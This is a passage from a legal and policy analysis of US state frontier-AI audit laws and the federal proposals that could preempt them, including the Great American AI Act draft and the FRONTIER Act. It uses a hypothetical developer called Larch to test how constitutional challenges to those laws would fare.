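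Something similar happened in insurance, despite accreditation. Life insurers moved liabilities to reinsurers they owned in states and offshore centres with looser rules. The economists Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo found that these liabilities grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. State regulators later extended their accreditation standards to some of these arrangements. Minimum standards were a reasonable response, but they came late because the original standards had not covered such transfers.

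If states must accept every assessment that meets a minimum standard, a stricter state can no longer insist on more, and the minimum becomes the most that anyone needs to do. States would also lose the chance to learn from each other's experiments. CSIS values state laws as test beds, and its comparison shows that states agree far more about publishing safety frameworks than about requiring outside assessment, so it is too early to settle on one answer about whether to require it.

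States could avoid much of this problem by sharing evidence while keeping their own limits. If a verifier found no dangerous answers in 3,000 questions, which supports a limit of 1 in 1,000, a state with that limit could accept the result. Connecticut could ask for another 27,000 questions instead of making the developer start again, as long as the model had not changed and the questions were suitable.

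For states to recognise each other's assessments, the minimum standard would have to cover the quality of the evidence rather than the level of acceptable risk. Assessors would need to be independent of the developer, record which version of the model they tested, and give every participating state the full results. Each state would also have to tell the others when it withdrew an assessor's approval. Connecticut's Act has no such requirement, so an organisation that lost its approval there could apply in another state before officials in that state learned of the withdrawal.

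## Federal law and the limits on state rules

Congress or the courts could undo much of this state legislation. Congress can override state rules by statute, which lawyers call preemption. A court can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily, or one that violates the First Amendment by forcing a company to speak. The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

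### Executive action against state AI laws

Under the Constitution, valid federal laws override state laws that conflict with them. An executive order is only an instruction to federal agencies, which can act against a state only with powers they already have.

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 tried to use several of those powers. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. Congress has probably not given a communications regulator authority over AI models.

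In 2026 the Justice Department intervened in court against Colorado's law on bias in automated decisions. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and that the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado has since replaced the law with a milder one. Because the state had already agreed to a pause, the court's order is weak evidence of how a contested case would end. But a lawsuit can evidently help change a state's policy without a final ruling.

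### Would Illinois's audit survive the pork test?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that states may not unduly burden that commerce. If Larch, the invented developer headquartered in California, asked a federal court to strike down Illinois's audit duty, the main precedent would be the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, but the Court let the ban stand.

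The Court's main concern was discrimination, meaning laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders. Illinois's duty applies equally to developers in Chicago and San Francisco. The fact that most frontier developers are in California doesn't make it discriminatory.

Larch could also argue that Illinois is regulating what happens in California, where the auditor would examine its records. The pork producers made a similar argument, and the Court refused to treat a law as almost automatically invalid just for changing how people do business elsewhere. Larch's argument is somewhat stronger because California regulated only pork sold in California, while an Illinois auditor would also examine how Larch manages models that nobody in Illinois can use. A developer with no Illinois customers might win on this ground, but Larch has customers there.

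Larch's last argument would be that the audit fails the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) because its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers alleged that California's ban would raise production costs by about 9% and still lost. The audit's cost would be tiny compared with Larch's revenue. The benefit to Illinois, a slightly lower chance of a disaster that harms its residents, is hard to measure. Three justices in *Ross* thought judges could not weigh such different things against each other, while the other six were willing to do so in some cases. Larch would probably lose under either view.

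Larch would have a stronger case if state laws made conflicting demands. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on lorries, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. Larch can obey the California, New York and Illinois laws at the same time, so it could not make this argument. In *Ross*, the Court also described such cases as mainly about transport.

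In a model federal statute, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, included a finding that the patchwork of state rules on AI developers "poses undue burdens on interstate commerce". Congress could adopt that finding and override the state laws even if a court would have upheld them.

### Can a state make a developer publish its audit?

Illinois requires Larch to publish its framework, its transparency reports and a redacted copy of each audit report. The First Amendment limits such requirements because it protects a right not to speak.

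Courts most readily uphold a state disclosure requirement when it covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what a business sells. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the disclosure must be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. A statement that 30 of 200 copies of a model's weights lacked a second approval should qualify as factual. Larch would have a stronger objection to publishing its own estimate of the chance that its model causes a catastrophe, or an auditor's opinion that its managers are too weak.

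Two appeals court decisions would help Larch. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court that covers California found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. In 2006, the court that covers Illinois struck down a rule requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because the label expressed an opinion rather than a fact.

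Both cases concerned judgements about other people's speech or art. Illinois could argue that an AI audit is more like a safety inspection of a chemical plant. That argument is stronger for security records than for predictions about catastrophic risk.

Even if Larch won, Illinois might keep much of its audit requirement. A court could strike down the duty to publish the report but leave the duties to hire an auditor and open the records, since neither requires Larch to express a view.

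### The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

Congress could displace the state laws much more reliably than a lawsuit could. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in a discussion draft. Under the draft, states would lose power over the development of AI models for three years, and the federal government would regulate it instead.

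Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would check whether the developer had complied with its framework, as in Illinois, and whether the framework was good enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the first audit would be due within a year of enactment and later ones every six months. Federal officials could demand extra audits, for example after a critical safety incident.

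The sponsors of the House discussion draft intended verifiers to have a federal licence, although IAPP's *A view from DC* describes them as "state-licensed". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would license them. Two law firms' briefings, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, say the same. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

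The preemption clause quoted in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) covers any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes training a model and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds, so the clause would preempt most of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

The draft could override much more. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does rather than what it appears to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect controlled how slaughterhouses operated, and federal law regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, the draft might override a child-safety law for chatbots if companies could obey that law only by retraining their models. Bullock would accept preemption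 limited to the subjects the federal rules cover, but he thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with a formal bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large frontier developers to have an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, under a clause that copies much of Illinois's wording. The auditor would not need a licence. Only "very large" frontier developers would need an IVO to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

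| | Illinois | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an outside check | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Compliance audit | Annual | At least every six months | Annual |
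| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | None | At least every six months | At least every six months, for very large developers |
| Who licenses assessors | Nobody | CAISI | Commerce Under Secretary for AI Security, for IVOs only |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Larch's framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can help with every step of making a virus. Suppose Larch has earned $6 billion and spent $8 billion on AI over the past three years. Under the June draft, a licensed IVO would have to judge whether that threshold was acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larch would count as large but not very large, so it would need only the compliance audit. The Under Secretary could still address the problem by setting minimum requirements for all frameworks, which Illinois's agency cannot do.

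A very large developer's IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to press for changes before the Under Secretary saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model by emergency order.

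In less urgent cases, the bill does not clearly require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. A developer could be fined for denying access or failing to respond, but not for rejecting the recommendations, unless the Under Secretary's rules made them binding. Bullock criticised the June draft for a similar gap.

The IVO assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that brings $20 billion in benefits a year and could cause a $1 trillion disaster would pass if the yearly chance of that disaster were below 2%. If eight developers each had a model just under that limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 15%. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

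The bill also has an administrative weakness. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. That official would have 180 days to write the licensing rules.

### What each proposal would do to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. This preemption clause has no expiry date. It also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the clause targets. Both points would weaken an argument by Illinois that its audit duty is not "new" because it became law before the federal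 bill.

California's SB 813 would probably survive federal preemption because it lets assessors apply for designation and places no duty on developers. The state's auditor registry, under AB 1405, should also survive because it regulates auditors. But the registry would have less to cover if the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 53, since developers would have no reason to pay for audits of their compliance with that law. Audits of compliance with other state laws, such as those on children's chatbots, could continue.

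Connecticut's pilot is voluntary and would probably survive as well. But neither Connecticut's approval nor California's designation would qualify an organisation for federal IVO work, so assessors of the largest developers might seek only the federal licence.

The VET AI Act, by Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for testing and verifying AI systems and would set up a committee to recommend qualifications for assessors. It would not require any developer to use an assessor.

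Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would let evaluators work without a licence, according to The Next Web. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

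| Proposal | Illinois's audits | California's designations and registry | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VET AI Act | Continue; NIST's guidelines could help define "best practices" | Continue; agency could draw on NIST's guidelines | Continues; applicants could use NIST's guidelines |
| June draft | Blocked for three years | Probably continue | Probably continues |
| FRONTIER Act | Blocked indefinitely | Probably continue, with fewer audits to cover | Probably continues |
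| Anthropic's October bill | At risk, depending on the new wording | Unclear | Unclear |

### A federal minimum or a replacement

A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can replace their rules. Federal medical privacy rules, for example, generally leave stricter state protections in force.

The difference matters most where state law is stricter. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an ordinary incident. If that were a minimum standard, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline and Larch would have to meet it, but if it replaced state law, Larch could take the full 15 days everywhere.

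A federal minimum leaves states free to respond to new dangers but does not guarantee consistency, since New York could still add its own licensed auditors. Congress could reduce the cost of a second audit by requiring states to accept the federal audit as evidence while letting them ask additional questions. The equivalence clauses in the frontier laws already do something similar for incident reports.

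The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules but give states some role in enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. New York's attorney general could therefore use her AI unit to enforce the federal rules in place of the state's own.

Replacing state rules with federal ones can also leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act's preemption would apply to every AI developer, including those that its audit duty leaves out. For example, Illinois would require an audit of a frontier developer that had $600 million in revenue last year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. The federal bill would not require one, because the developer's AI spending is below $1 billion, but it would still forbid Illinois to do so.

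### The case for one national system

Supporters of preemption often point to the number of states that could pass their own laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana warns that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China overtake the United States. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, also wants uniform standards, according to Obernolte's office. This argument is weak for the three current frontier laws, because most of the extra work of complying with all three is duplicate filing.

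Bullock has a better reason, which is that the federal government has far more money and expertise than any state. He notes that Illinois gave its agency no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so he expects developers to favour undemanding auditors. Federal officials could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licences, but they would need the will to do so, and Bullock points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

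King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for relying on licensed organisations to assess safeguards instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. This would help the rules keep up with new models. But Congress could license these organisations without preempting stricter state laws.

### The case for keeping state authority

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws immediately, while the federal market for assessors would take years to build. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, it would block the Illinois audits due to start in January 2028, and the federal audit duty would not begin until July 2028. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation able to take on the work. If the Under Secretary granted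 that licence in mid-2028, the requirement would start in mid-2029.

Congress could easily fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties began. The group's objection to permanent preemption is harder to resolve. If the federal rules turned out too weak, states could do little until Congress changed them, and Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws.

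States passed their frontier laws as a first step, and Bullock expects worse risks to build support for stronger ones between 2027 and 2029. The June draft would have blocked those stronger laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. LawAI, where Bullock works, thinks a court would probably not count SB 53 as a general law, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies.

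Some conservatives also defend state authority. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called federal preemption a "non-starter".

### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and BillTrack50 lists it as referred to committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

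Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the elections to make a federal standard and tougher oversight possible but not to end the patchwork of state laws. Party control alone will not settle preemption. Trahan and two other Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, but the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic group, rejected the June draft in its *STATEMENT* (2026) because the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

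Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. He wants to limit state AI laws, but the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Democrats could offer him preemption in return for stronger federal audits. If the two sides do not reach a deal by the end of 2027, Illinois's audit duty will start on January 1, 2028, unless a court or the state legislature stops it.
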